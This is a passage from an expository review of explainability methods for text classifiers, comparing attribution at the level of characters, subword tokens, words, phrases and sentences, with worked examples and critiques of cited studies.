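Both numbers went up in five of the nine cases. Only the linear model on hate speech lost a lot of accuracy, and the version Resck and colleagues chose gave ordinary labels a weight of just 0.002. They picked the models by hand from results on the test data, so the reported gains are probably a little too high.

They also checked whether the explanations stayed faithful. In most cases, the highlighted words alone reproduced the model's original output more closely than before. Removing those words usually changed the output slightly less, which suggests the models also relied a little more on the rest of the text.

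Resck and colleagues argue that a trade-off must exist once the model's design is fixed, because the training that gives the most accurate labels will rarely also give the best match with the words people mark. Their results suggest that the loss of accuracy is often small. But this match measures only plausibility, and Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, question whether scores for single words or tokens are reliable and useful to people.

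## Can a character-level decision be explained in words?

A character-level decision can often be explained in words, because the explanation doesn't have to use the same units as the input. If a network receives "terible service, never again" as 28 characters, a developer can still score each of the four words, either by hiding the word and measuring how the output changes or by scoring every letter and adding up the scores within the word. Hiding words works with any classifier. Adding up letter scores is riskier, because the totals can be badly wrong.

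### Hiding a whole word

Suppose a character-level network gives the review a 90% probability of being negative. The developer runs the network four more times, leaving out a different word each time.

| Word left out | Probability of "negative" | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| terible | 78% | 12 points |
| service | 91% | −1 point |
| never | 70% | 20 points |
| again | 85% | 5 points |

This table is as easy to read as one for a word-level model. It also gives the misspelled word 12 points, because the network responded to it.

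The comma should be a unit too, since a character-level network can respond to it. This gives LIME and SHAP 32 subsets to test instead of 16.

Word scores don't show which letters within a word affected the network's decision. The network may have learned that "terible" means "terrible", or it may respond to any word that ends in "ible". To find out, the developer can edit the word instead of removing it. If "terrible" also gives 90% but "edible" gives only 78%, the ending alone probably doesn't explain the score.

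The way a developer hides a word can also affect the score. The 2015 network encodes blanks and spaces identically, so blanking "never" leaves a gap of seven spaces, which is rare in the training data. Deleting the word closes the gap but shifts the letters of "terible service", and that alone can change the output a little.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* compares deleting words with replacing them with a mask symbol, in a small model that takes subword tokens and returns label probabilities. On one task, deleting the words with the highest scores lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.66 on average, and masking the same words lowered it by 0.60. The mask symbol did not appear in the model's pretraining, which may explain the difference. But the scores came from deleting words, so the comparison favoured deletion.

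### When letter scores don't add up

Two networks could each add 1 to the score for "negative" when they detect the word "bad". One detects it only when all three letters are present, while the other still detects it if one letter is missing. Removing the whole word lowers the score by 1 in both networks.

Removing one letter at a time overcounts the influence of "bad" in the strict network, as it did with "never" earlier. The three letter scores add up to 3. In the tolerant network, removing any single letter has no effect, so the scores add up to 0 and "bad" seems to have had no influence.

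Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, always add up to the total change in the network's output. They average each letter's effect over every order in which the letters can be added. The strict network's output rises when the third letter is added, and the tolerant network's rises when the second is added. Each letter comes third in a third of the orders and second in another third, so it gets 1/3 in both networks, and the word's total is 1.

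The scores are now identical, though, even though a single typo would defeat one network and not the other. To distinguish the networks, a developer can measure how two letters $i$ and $j$ interact, given a set $S$ of other letters that are present:

$$f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)$$

In the strict network, this is 0 when the third letter is absent and 1 when it is present, so the average is 1/2. In the tolerant network, the corresponding values are 1 and −1, so the average is 0. With three units, this average is the Shapley interaction index. A positive index means two units have more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means their effects overlap.

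| Measure | Strict network | Tolerant network |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the whole word | 1 | 1 |
| Removing one letter at a time, total | 3 | 0 |
| Shapley values, total | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction between two letters | 1/2 | 0 |

Whole words can cause the same problem as the letters in the tolerant network. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* tested models that had to label a medical note "immediate" if it contained any of several code words, such as "velvet". When a note contained two code words, removing one barely changed the output. Only 64% of the words ranked highest by removing one word at a time were real code words, compared with 98% for Kernel SHAP. When the rule required both words, each method scored 97%.

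The experiment also tested whether interactions help readers predict a model's decisions, but the readers were four other language models, not people. They predicted the labels for 55 notes without access to the rule. The largest got 80% right with ordinary SHAP scores and 98% when it was also given the pairs of words that could replace each other and the pairs that had to occur together. One of the others improved by a similar amount, but the remaining two improved little or not at all.

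Another problem with Shapley values for letters is that adding them up to score words gives longer words more credit just for having more letters. Suppose a network adds 1 to its output only when it detects every letter of "not recommended". Ignoring the space, each of the 14 letters gets 1/14, so "not" gets 0.21 and "recommended" gets 0.79. If the developer treats the two words as the units instead, each gets 0.5, since neither has any effect without the other. A developer who wants word scores should therefore compute Shapley values by removing whole words rather than letters.

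### A network with exact letter contributions

Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, designed a character-level network in which the letter contributions do add up exactly. Like an LSTM, it processes one character at a time and keeps a list of numbers called its state. Every character in the alphabet has its own matrix $W$ and its own vector $b$, which the network uses to update the state $h$:

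$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}$$

Here $x_t$ is the character at position $t$. Most networks also have steps that set negative numbers to zero or compress large ones, and those steps mix the effects of different inputs. This network only multiplies and adds, so a developer can separate its output into one part for each character. The contribution of the character at position $s$ to the output at position $t$ is

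$$\kappa_s^t = W_{\text{out}}\, W_{x_t} W_{x_{t-1}} \cdots W_{x_{s+1}}\, b_{x_s}$$

where $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the state into output scores. The contribution of a word is the sum of the contributions of its letters.

A toy version with a single number as its state shows how this works. The state starts at 0, and the network processes "bad".

| Character | Multiply state by | Then add | New state | Contribution to the final state |
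|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.2 |
| a | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 |
| d | 1.5 | −0.2 | 1.15 | −0.2 |

The contributions add up to the final state, 1.15, but they don't measure how much that state would change if a letter were deleted. Deleting "a" lowers the final state by 0.75, to 0.4, although the contribution of "a" was only 0.15. The drop is larger because "a" also doubled what came from "b", and the formula counts that increase in the contribution of "b".

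In general, a word's contribution depends on the characters after it and never on those before it. At the end of a text, "bad" therefore contributes the same amount in "not bad" as in "very bad", and any difference between the phrases must appear in the contributions of "not" and "very". The arithmetic is exact, but most readers would expect "not" to change the score for "bad".

Foerster and colleagues trained the network to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. In one example, the text so far is "annual reve", which could continue as "revenue" or "reverse". From "reve" alone, the network would predict "r", but the summed contribution of the letters in "annual" shifts the prediction to "n". This sum is an exact word-level explanation of a character-level decision.

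The network predicted Wikipedia text about as well as an LSTM when both had about 1.3 million weights (1.58 and 1.59 bits per character). On a much larger benchmark, it did clearly worse, scoring 1.36 bits against 1.1 for an LSTM of similar size. It also relied mostly on nearby text, since its predictions hardly improved when it was given more than the last ten characters. Foerster and colleagues didn't test it on classification. The formula would still hold if the output scores were for labels, but the network might have trouble with a long review whose main complaint comes at the start.

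Character-level input makes this design practical. Each input symbol needs its own matrix, so 27 characters and a state of 216 numbers require 27 × 216² weights, or about 1.3 million. A vocabulary of 30,000 words would require 1.4 billion. The developer can still get an entry for any word, such as "never" or the misspelling "terible", because applying its letters one after another is equivalent to applying a single matrix and a single vector.

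### Scoring a group of letters together

Ordinary convolutional networks don't have this property, but a method called contextual decomposition can approximate it. W. James Murdoch and colleagues developed it for LSTMs, and Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, extended it to CNNs that take characters. The developer chooses a group of letters, and the method splits every number $z$ inside the network into a part that comes from those letters and a part that comes from everything else:

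$$z = \beta + \gamma$$

A filter only multiplies and adds, so contextual decomposition can easily split its result into two parts: $\beta$, which comes from the chosen letters, and the rest. Splitting is harder when the network sets negative results to zero. The method then averages how much the chosen letters change the result across every order of adding them, the other letters and the filter's constant. At max-pooling, it keeps the two parts from the position with the highest total. The last layer multiplies $\beta$ by the weights for a label to give the chosen letters' score for that label.

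For example, a filter that works like the strict network for "bad" could have a weight of 1 for each letter and a constant of −2. Its output is 3 − 2 = 1 for the whole word and 0 if any letter is missing. If the method adds the word before the constant, the word raises the output from 0 to 3. If it adds the constant first, the word raises the output from 0 to 1. The word's score is the average of these increases, 2, and the constant's score is −1.

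Each letter scored separately gets 5/6, for a total of 2.5. So the letter scores don't add up to the word's score, and neither number matches the 1 that the network loses without the word. Godin and colleagues acknowledge that the split is approximate, although the parts of each split always add up to the right total. The method is more useful for ranking groups of letters than for measuring their effects.

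Godin and colleagues first checked whether their method could find a cue they had planted. They trained a CNN to tell singular from plural Spanish words and added an artificial character to the start of some of them. When every singular word had this character and no plural word did, the network classified all the singular test words correctly, and the character got the highest score each time. When the character was equally common in both groups, and so useless as a cue, its score was negligible and other letters scored higher. This is a reasonable sanity check, but an easy one, because the cue was a single character that didn't depend on any others.

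### Do the letters match what linguists mark?

The main experiment tested networks on morphological tagging, which means identifying grammatical features of a word, such as number, gender or tense. The networks received one word at a time, without the surrounding sentence. A word-level explanation would be useless here because the word is the entire input. To explain why a network labelled the Spanish word "económicas" as feminine and plural, we need to know whether it relied on the "a" and the "s" at the end.

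Godin and colleagues trained a CNN and an LSTM that processes words in both directions. They compared the letters with the highest scores against endings that linguists had marked by hand. The table compares the networks' accuracy, in percent, with that of always choosing the most common answer.

| Language | Words with marked endings | Most common answer | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 278 | 82.2 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
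| Spanish | 340 | 72.4 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Swedish | 137 | 69.8 | 90.1 | 89.5 |

(The second column counts pairs of a word and a feature, so "económicas" counts twice.)

For nearly all the networks, the highest-scoring group of letters was the marked ending in at least half the cases. When Godin and colleagues counted the two highest-scoring groups and considered only adjacent letters, the match rose to between 76% and 93%. The training data did not mark where endings begin, so this is good evidence that the networks learned rules that linguists would recognise. However, the test made matching easier by comparing only groups of the same length as the marked ending.

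Some mismatches also made sense. Many feminine nouns in Spanish don't end in "a", and the networks also responded to "ad", as in "ciudad" ("city"), and "ió", as in "precisión". In Swedish, they responded to "na", which reliably indicates a plural because it occurs only after other plural endings.

Other mismatches are harder to justify. For "kronor", the plural of "krona", the Swedish currency, the CNN's top pair was "o" and "r", the plural ending. The LSTM's top pair was "k" and "r", one letter from the start of the word and one from the ending. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy on Swedish, but only the CNN's explanation would make sense to a Swedish speaker.

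Godin and colleagues also looked at 243 Spanish words that end in "a" but aren't feminine, such as the verb form "gusta" ("likes"). The CNN wrongly labelled 44 of them as feminine. In "gusta", which it got right, the final "a" counted towards feminine, but the stem "gust" counted more strongly against it. The evidence for feminine was about equally strong in the words the network got wrong and the words it got right. The evidence against feminine seemed stronger in the words it got right, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

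### Classifiers with readable letter patterns

People could understand letter-based decisions long before neural networks. Godin and colleagues describe a 1994 tagger by Eric Brill that learned rules such as changing a word's tag from "common noun" to "plural common noun" if the word ends in "s". The rule wrongly tags "mistress" as plural, and a reader can see that the final "s" caused the error.

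Linear models on character n-grams are nearly as transparent as bag-of-words models. They use the same sum, with a weight for each run of letters instead of each word. For example, to decide whether "estación" is Spanish or Portuguese, such a model adds up the weights of the letter runs in the word.

| Three-letter run | Weight for Spanish |
|---|---|
| est | 0 |
| sta | 0 |
| tac | 0 |
| aci | 0.1 |
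| ció | 0.9 |
| ión | 1.2 |

The score is 2.2, and nearly all of it comes from "ción". A reader who knows that the Portuguese word is "estação" can check that this makes sense. For language identification, a list of letter patterns may be a better explanation than a list of words, because the patterns also apply to words the reader has never seen.

Spelling can also be the reason for a decision in spam filtering. If a message contains "fr33 m0ney", a word-level model may have no entry for either word, while a character n-gram model can give a high weight to "r33" and "m0n". Most people would recognise those strings as attempts to disguise a word.

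Decisions about authorship are harder to explain in words. The model's calculation is as transparent as in the Spanish example, but readers learn little about the writer from a useful character sequence such as "umm".

A developer can also add up n-gram weights to get word scores, but has to decide how to count the runs that cross a space. Of the nine three-character runs in "never again", three are inside "never", three are inside "again", and three contain the space. Deleting "never" and the space removes six runs, so the score changes by the sum of their weights. Adding only the weights of the three runs inside "never" can give quite a different total.

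### Merging subword tokens

Most current classifiers take subword tokens, which create a smaller version of the same problem. If a tokenizer splits "terible" into "ter" and "##ible", an attribution method may return two scores when a reader wants one for the whole word. *Interpreto* compares five attribution libraries and lists itself as the only one that lets users choose between tokens, words and sentences.

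Gradient-based methods measure how the output responds to small changes in the input numbers. For these methods, the Interpreto library scores each token and then merges the scores. Its *Integrated Gradients* documentation page lists five rules for merging. For example, a rule might have to combine a score of 0.3 for "ter" and −0.5 for "##ible" into one score for the whole word.

| Merging rule | Score for "terible" |
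|---|---|
| Mean (the default) | −0.1 |
| Sum | −0.2 |
| Maximum | 0.3 |
| Minimum | −0.5 |
| Signed maximum (the score furthest from zero) | −0.5 |

The same word can count for the label or against it, depending on the rule used to combine its token scores. Taking the mean, which is the default, also breaks the totals that some methods guarantee. If a tokenizer splits a word into four pieces that score 0.25 each, the word contributed 1, but its mean is 0.25, the same as a whole word that scored 0.25. Summing the scores avoids this problem, but only if the token scores were additive to begin with.

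Developers should also choose the unit explicitly instead of relying on the default. The *Integrated Gradients* page gives words as the default, while a code comment in Interpreto's *Attribution walkthrough* gives tokens.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* avoids merging by removing whole words from the text. Its models use three incompatible tokenizers, so token scores would have been hard to compare across models. To check whether words were too coarse, the study also scored subword tokens for one small model on 100 texts. It then deleted the highest-scoring units, from 1% to 50% of each text, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted label. With Kernel SHAP, the fall was 0.658 for words and 0.662 for tokens on a task about pairs of sentences. Across four attribution methods and four settings, the falls for words and tokens never differed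 by more than 0.02.

This suggests that a developer loses little by scoring whole words. But the texts were in ordinary English, where many words are a single token anyway. The result might not hold for heavily misspelled text, or for a language in which the tokenizer splits most words into many pieces. The study also never merged token scores, so it doesn't support any of the five merging rules.

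### Word-like units inside a byte-level model

All these methods need someone outside the model to decide where words begin and end. A byte-level model may also group letters internally. When Wang and colleagues' model copied text without spaces, its attention gathered near the ends of the original words. If a developer could find those groups, explanations might use them as units that come from the model itself.

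The groups seem to become useful only in later layers. Replacing each group with an average did little harm in layers 21 to 27, but it hurt performance when Wang and colleagues started much earlier than layer 17. The earlier layers apparently depend on the separate bytes, perhaps because they are still building the groups.

The model's predictions have a similar structure. It could predict 57% of bytes almost perfectly, with a loss below 0.1 bits, while 7% had a loss above 4 bits. The high-loss bytes tended to be near the boundaries between groups. When Wang and colleagues averaged the losses over the bytes in each subword token, the distribution closely matched that of a subword model. So much of the byte-level model's difficulty is in predicting the start of a group, and it can usually predict the rest.

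To turn this into an explanation, a developer would first need to get the groups from the classifier itself, not from a separate model as in the averaging experiment.

The developer would also have to show that a group affects the label. One test would be to replace what the network has stored at the end of "never" with what it stores at the end of "always" in another review, and see whether the label "negative" becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues studied copying, text prediction and question answering, so nobody has yet run this test on their model as a classifier.

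Even a clear change in the label wouldn't prove that "never" was responsible. By the later layers, the position at the end of "never" may also contain information about "service" or "terible", just as some language models store the sentiment of nearby words at a comma. The developer would need to change those other words and check that the information at that position stays the same before reporting "never" as the reason.

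## Are words the best unit for an explanation?

Turning a character-level decision into word scores helps only if readers need word scores. Most explanation tools are built on that assumption, but scoring the four words in "not bad at all" separately leaves the reader to work out the effect of the whole phrase. A developer could also score phrases, sentences or paragraphs.

The best unit depends on what the explanation is for. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) adds utility to the qualities of faithfulness and plausibility. Utility is how much an explanation helps someone do a task, such as catching a wrong label. A larger unit can improve one of these qualities and worsen another.

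### Negation and scattered cues

Suppose a classifier scores texts for praise. The text "good" scores 1, "not" scores 0, "not good" scores −1 and an empty text scores 0. The table shows three ways to explain the −1.

| Method | "not" | "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one word at a time | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Score the phrase as one unit | – | – | −1 |

"Good" raises the score by 1 on its own and lowers it by 1 after "not". These effects cancel, so its Shapley value is 0, and a reader might think the classifier ignored it. Removing one word at a time makes "good" look like a criticism. The phrase score is correct and easy to understand, but it doesn't show that "not" reversed the meaning.

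Some complaints, such as "I've had better meals on planes", contain no negative word. If a network subtracts 1 from its score only when it detects all six of these words, each word gets a Shapley value of −1/6. If "cold" appears elsewhere in the review and lowers the score by 0.3, it comes first in a list of negative words, even though the clause about planes lowers the score more than three times as much.

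Word scores also can't show that a model compared two parts of a text. In Sun's fact-checking example, a claim and the evidence for it both mention "Rodney", and this match supports the claim. Highlighting both mentions doesn't show whether the model connected them. Scores for pairs of words can show this, but a 45-word news item has 990 pairs, so a reader would need a short selection of them.

### Are sentence scores more reliable?

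Zafar and colleagues compared word-piece and sentence scores for BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They used IMDB film reviews (10 sentences on average), medical abstracts (eight) and Wikipedia articles (117). The Wikipedia task was to tell promotional articles from neutral ones.

In one test, they trained each network twice with different random starting weights. On IMDB and Wikipedia, the two copies gave the same label to at least 96% of the test texts, so one might expect their explanations to agree too. Zafar and colleagues took the top quarter of the units from each copy, $A$ and $B$, and measured the overlap:

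$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If each copy picks two sentences and they share one, the overlap is 1/3.

With SHAP scores for BERT on IMDB, the top sentences were identical in 53% of reviews, while the top tokens were never identical. Sentences had a higher median overlap than tokens for all four models on IMDB and the medical abstracts, but on Wikipedia tokens had the higher median overlap for all four, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

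A perfect match is much easier with sentences, because the top quarter of an eight-sentence review is only two sentences, while the top quarter of a 232-word review is 58 words. A mismatch can also occur when the explanation method works correctly, because two networks can reach the same label for different reasons, and faithful explanations should then differ.

Another test compared each trained network with a copy whose final layers had random weights. The two networks' explanations should have little in common. For BERT on IMDB, their top sentences had no overlap in 49% of reviews, compared with only 8% for their top tokens. Sentences did better than tokens in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

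But chance alone would produce much of this result. If you pick two sentences at random from an eight-sentence review, and then pick two again, the two pairs have no sentence in common about 54% of the time. Two random sets of 58 words out of 232 nearly always share some. Sentence scores can therefore do well on this test without containing any useful information. With Integrated Gradients, tokens did better in 10 of the 12 combinations.

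Sentence scores had a clearer advantage when Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP, which samples subsets at random, ten times on the same text. The top sentences overlapped more between runs than the top tokens did in every combination, by 12 to 67 points. For a text with ten sentences, SHAP drew 2,068 samples, about twice the number of possible subsets, so the scores depended little on which subsets it drew.

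Sentences mostly lost their stability advantage over tokens when the tokens were scored first and their scores were added up within each sentence. The results then ranged from 17 points worse than tokens to 13 points better. So the stability came from having fewer units to test, and a developer could probably get much of it by dividing the text into a few phrases.

### What happened when people used the scores

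Zafar and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to label 50 texts each. Some saw plain text, and others saw 10% of the text highlighted, either as separate words or as sentences. The highlights came from BERT, and the workers had to give the correct label, whatever BERT had predicted. The times in the table are for all 50 texts.

| Highlighting | IMDB accuracy | IMDB time | Wikipedia accuracy | Wikipedia time |
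|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 35 minutes | 62% | 38 minutes |
| Words | 80% | 35 minutes | 61% | 52 minutes |
| Sentences | 84% | 35 minutes | 65% | 34 minutes |

Highlighting words or sentences made people less accurate on film reviews, and highlighting words did more harm. On Wikipedia, highlighted sentences seemed to help a little, while highlighted words mainly slowed people down.

The differences between words and sentences are less certain than they look. On film reviews, the direct comparison gave p = 0.03, above the 0.017 threshold that Zafar and colleagues had set to correct for multiple comparisons. They described the gain in accuracy on Wikipedia as significant, but their test across the three groups gave p = 0.19. The tests also treated the 4,100 answers as independent, although they came from about 82 people.

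BERT was 92% accurate on IMDB and 94% on Wikipedia. People who saw its highlights did much worse, so the highlights evidently left out most of what made the model accurate.

Sentence scores did worse than token scores on a measure of faithfulness. Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units from each text until BERT's prediction changed. On IMDB, they had to remove 15% of the text with token scores and 61% with sentence scores. On Wikipedia, the figures were 38% and 57%. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because removing a sentence also removes its unimportant words. Still, token scores were better at locating what BERT relied on, even though sentence scores helped the people doing the task more.

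### Removing words can break the text

The deletion test may also make word scores look too good, because a text with missing words is the kind of unfamiliar input that Hase and colleagues warned about. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*. From each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they removed either one sentence or as many random words as that sentence contained. They compared BERT's internal representations of the altered and original passages using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points has to move to match another. The distance was 8.6 after removing words and 4.1 after removing sentences, so missing words took a passage further from ordinary text.

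They then tested explanations of a classifier that decides whether a passage answers a question. The correct explanation was the sentence containing the answer. Their method removes a few sentences at a time and fits a linear model to the results. With 10 runs of the classifier, it scored 88.6% for overlap with the correct sentence. LIME, with its word scores added up by sentence, got 37.7% with 10 runs and 58.0% with 100.

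This benchmark favours sentences because the target is always a sentence. It also assumes that the classifier relies on the same sentence a person would. That is a reasonable guess for an accurate model, but it means the test partly measures how plausible an explanation seems to people.

In another example from Rychener and colleagues, a classifier labels a film review negative. LIME highlights "worst", while the sentence explanation shows that the reviewer was complaining about the "worst villain". They count this context as an advantage of sentences. But the classifier used TF-IDF features, which normally ignore word order, so it probably could not connect "worst" with "villain". The single word is therefore closer to what the classifier used, although the sentence gives the reader more information about the review.

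Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may suit tweets better than sentences do, and that paragraphs may be better for long documents whose sentences depend heavily on each other.

### Phrases and topics

Phrases can keep "not good" together without highlighting a whole sentence. Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SELFEXPLAIN*, built a classifier that scores phrases as part of its normal operation. A parser, which is a program that analyses grammar, splits the text into phrases. The score for phrase $j$ is

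$$r_j = P(\text{label} \mid \text{text}) - P(\text{label} \mid \text{text without phrase } j)$$

The model estimates the second probability from its internal representations, so it doesn't have to process broken text. It also finds phrases in the training data that resemble the input. For a review that mentions "the good soup", it might find "great food".

Adding these features to RoBERTa raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 0.8 points on five datasets, so the phrase explanations did not reduce its accuracy. Fourteen computer science students judged explanations of 50 film comments and rated SelfExplain's as easier to understand than those from two common methods.

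The phrases don't always make sense, though. For a comment that a film "suffers from the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative", the top phrases were "comprehensible" and "the lack of". This separates the negation from the word it applies to, which phrases are supposed to prevent.

Phrases from other reviews in the training data can reveal the predicted label without showing what in this review led to it. For one negative comment about a film that felt too long, the model retrieved "heart attack". Rajagopal and colleagues trained a separate classifier using only these phrases, and it was 93% accurate, compared with 90% for one that used the full text. They took this as evidence that the explanations reflect the model's predictions, but the phrases could produce that accuracy just by revealing the label.

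Long reviews often praise one thing and criticise another. *Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) describes HINT, a classifier that explains these reviews at several levels. It highlights words, gives each sentence a topic and a sentiment, and groups sentences on the same topic. In one example, a reviewer liked a film's soundtrack but disliked its acting and script. A list of words such as "junk" and "enjoy" leaves the overall label unclear, whereas HINT shows that the negative topic has more weight.

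HINT was 89.1% accurate on IMDB, compared with 87.6% for the BERT model that Yan and colleagues trained. Zafar and colleagues' BERT reached 92% on a different split of the same reviews, so HINT's 1.5-point lead isn't strong evidence that it is more accurate than BERT.

Three evaluators rated explanations for 100 texts from 1 to 5. For "faithfulness", HINT got 4.28 and the best word-level method got 4.06. But people can't see what a network used, so these ratings are better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. A deletion test is more relevant. Removing 60 words that HINT identified lowered its accuracy by 4.6%, while removing 60 words that the word-level method chose lowered that method's accuracy by 2.3%. HINT's words included "scripts" and "mysteries", which indicate a topic more than an opinion.

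### Letting people choose the groups

Parsers and sentence splitters can divide a text in unhelpful places. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced CafGa, a tool for explaining language models that lets users group the words themselves. Users can start with words, sentences or paragraphs, then separate out any phrase they want to test. CafGa uses Kernel SHAP to score the groups.

CafGa also plots how quickly the model's answer changes as the highest-scoring groups are removed, and how quickly the answer returns as they are added back. The horizontal axis shows the percentage of words removed or added, so a large group doesn't get an unfair advantage. CafGa uses these curves to calculate a fidelity score, which lets users see when their groups are too coarse.

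In Boyle and colleagues' example, GPT-4o-mini has to decide whether to recommend a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare to someone who won't eat raw meat, and it correctly answers "no". Scoring whole sentences identifies the two relevant sentences, with a fidelity of 0.77. Fidelity rises to 0.96 when the user separates phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish". It was lower for whole sentences because each highlighted sentence also contained words that made little difference.

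Ten people, six of them with machine learning experience, used CafGa to explain answers on five kinds of task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users rated its ease of use 5.0 and the others rated it 3.0, but both groups found it helpful for understanding the model (5.8 and 6.3, respectively).

Four experts then compared these human-made explanations with those from two automatic methods. They chose the human-made explanation as the most helpful 64% of the time, against 28% and 8% for the automatic ones. Choosing at random would give 33%. The experts did not have to predict the model's answers, so their preference doesn't establish that the explanations improved their understanding. Boyle and colleagues also acknowledge that the fidelity score is partly circular, since both the explanation and the test depend on removing text.

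### What a larger unit hides

"Terible service, never again" is a single sentence, so a sentence-level explanation would highlight all of it without showing whether the classifier relied on "never" or on the misspelling. AG News items are also short, with few sentences to choose from.

Units larger than words can also hide a bad reason for a decision. The linear model that Arras and colleagues tested used the name "henry" as evidence that a post was about space. If "henry" appeared in a sentence that also mentioned an orbit, highlighting the whole sentence would make the decision look sensible, while highlighting only the name would expose the problem.

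Explanations need units smaller than words to show spelling cues. In "fr33 m0ney", the digits in place of letters may be the only reason for a spam label, but highlighting the whole sentence would suggest that the classifier had responded to an offer of money.

A developer can start with sentences and then score the words inside the most important ones. Rychener and colleagues note that this reduces the number of subsets to test, but the second step still breaks up the text. Any highlighting can also draw attention away from the rest of the text. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), one participant worried that they might accept code that handled the highlighted requirements well and overlook problems with the others.

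### Can people use highlighted words?

People often prefer explanations in full sentences to highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare the two as explanations of why a product review was labelled real or fake. On a scale from −2 (highlighting is much better) to 2 (written text is much better), the average was 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. Real and fake reviews use similar words, and Naveed and colleagues expect highlighting to work better for topics and sentiment, where particular words often indicate the label.

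The study didn't measure whether the explanations were faithful to the classifier, and there is reason to doubt that they were. A language model wrote them after being prompted to judge the review itself and to be "convincing". One explanation cites awkward punctuation between sentences, but the highlighted version of the same review has no full stops or commas. If the classifier received the text in that form, that punctuation can't have affected its prediction.

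Highlighted words could also let people correct a classifier. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, ran two experiments in which some participants edited the list of words most relevant to a text's topic. Editing did not change how much they trusted the system or how accurate they thought it was. Participants in every group believed the system was improving, although its accuracy stayed the same. The experiments measured people's impressions, so they don't show whether the edits would improve a real classifier.

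Asking people to predict what a model will do is a more direct test of understanding. Rajagopal and colleagues tried this with three judges and 16 texts, and reported that SelfExplain's explanations improved the judges' predictions by 22% on average. The result is encouraging, but the test was far too small to be conclusive.

Hong and Roth (2026) ran a much larger test in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, but with a language model in place of people. They gave GPT-5-mini another model's answer to a question about a passage, then had it predict that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows how much different explanations of the first answer improved GPT-5-mini's predictions, in percentage points, across 1,204 pairs of questions.

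| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and token together | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Fluent rewrite by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

A single token gave almost no help, and adding tokens to the sentence made it less useful. The rewritten explanations were more fluent but improved predictions by only about 2 points, so an explanation that reads well isn't necessarily more useful. Sentences may suit question answering better than classification, since an answer usually depends on a particular statement in the passage, while a single word like "dreadful" can be enough to predict a sentiment label.
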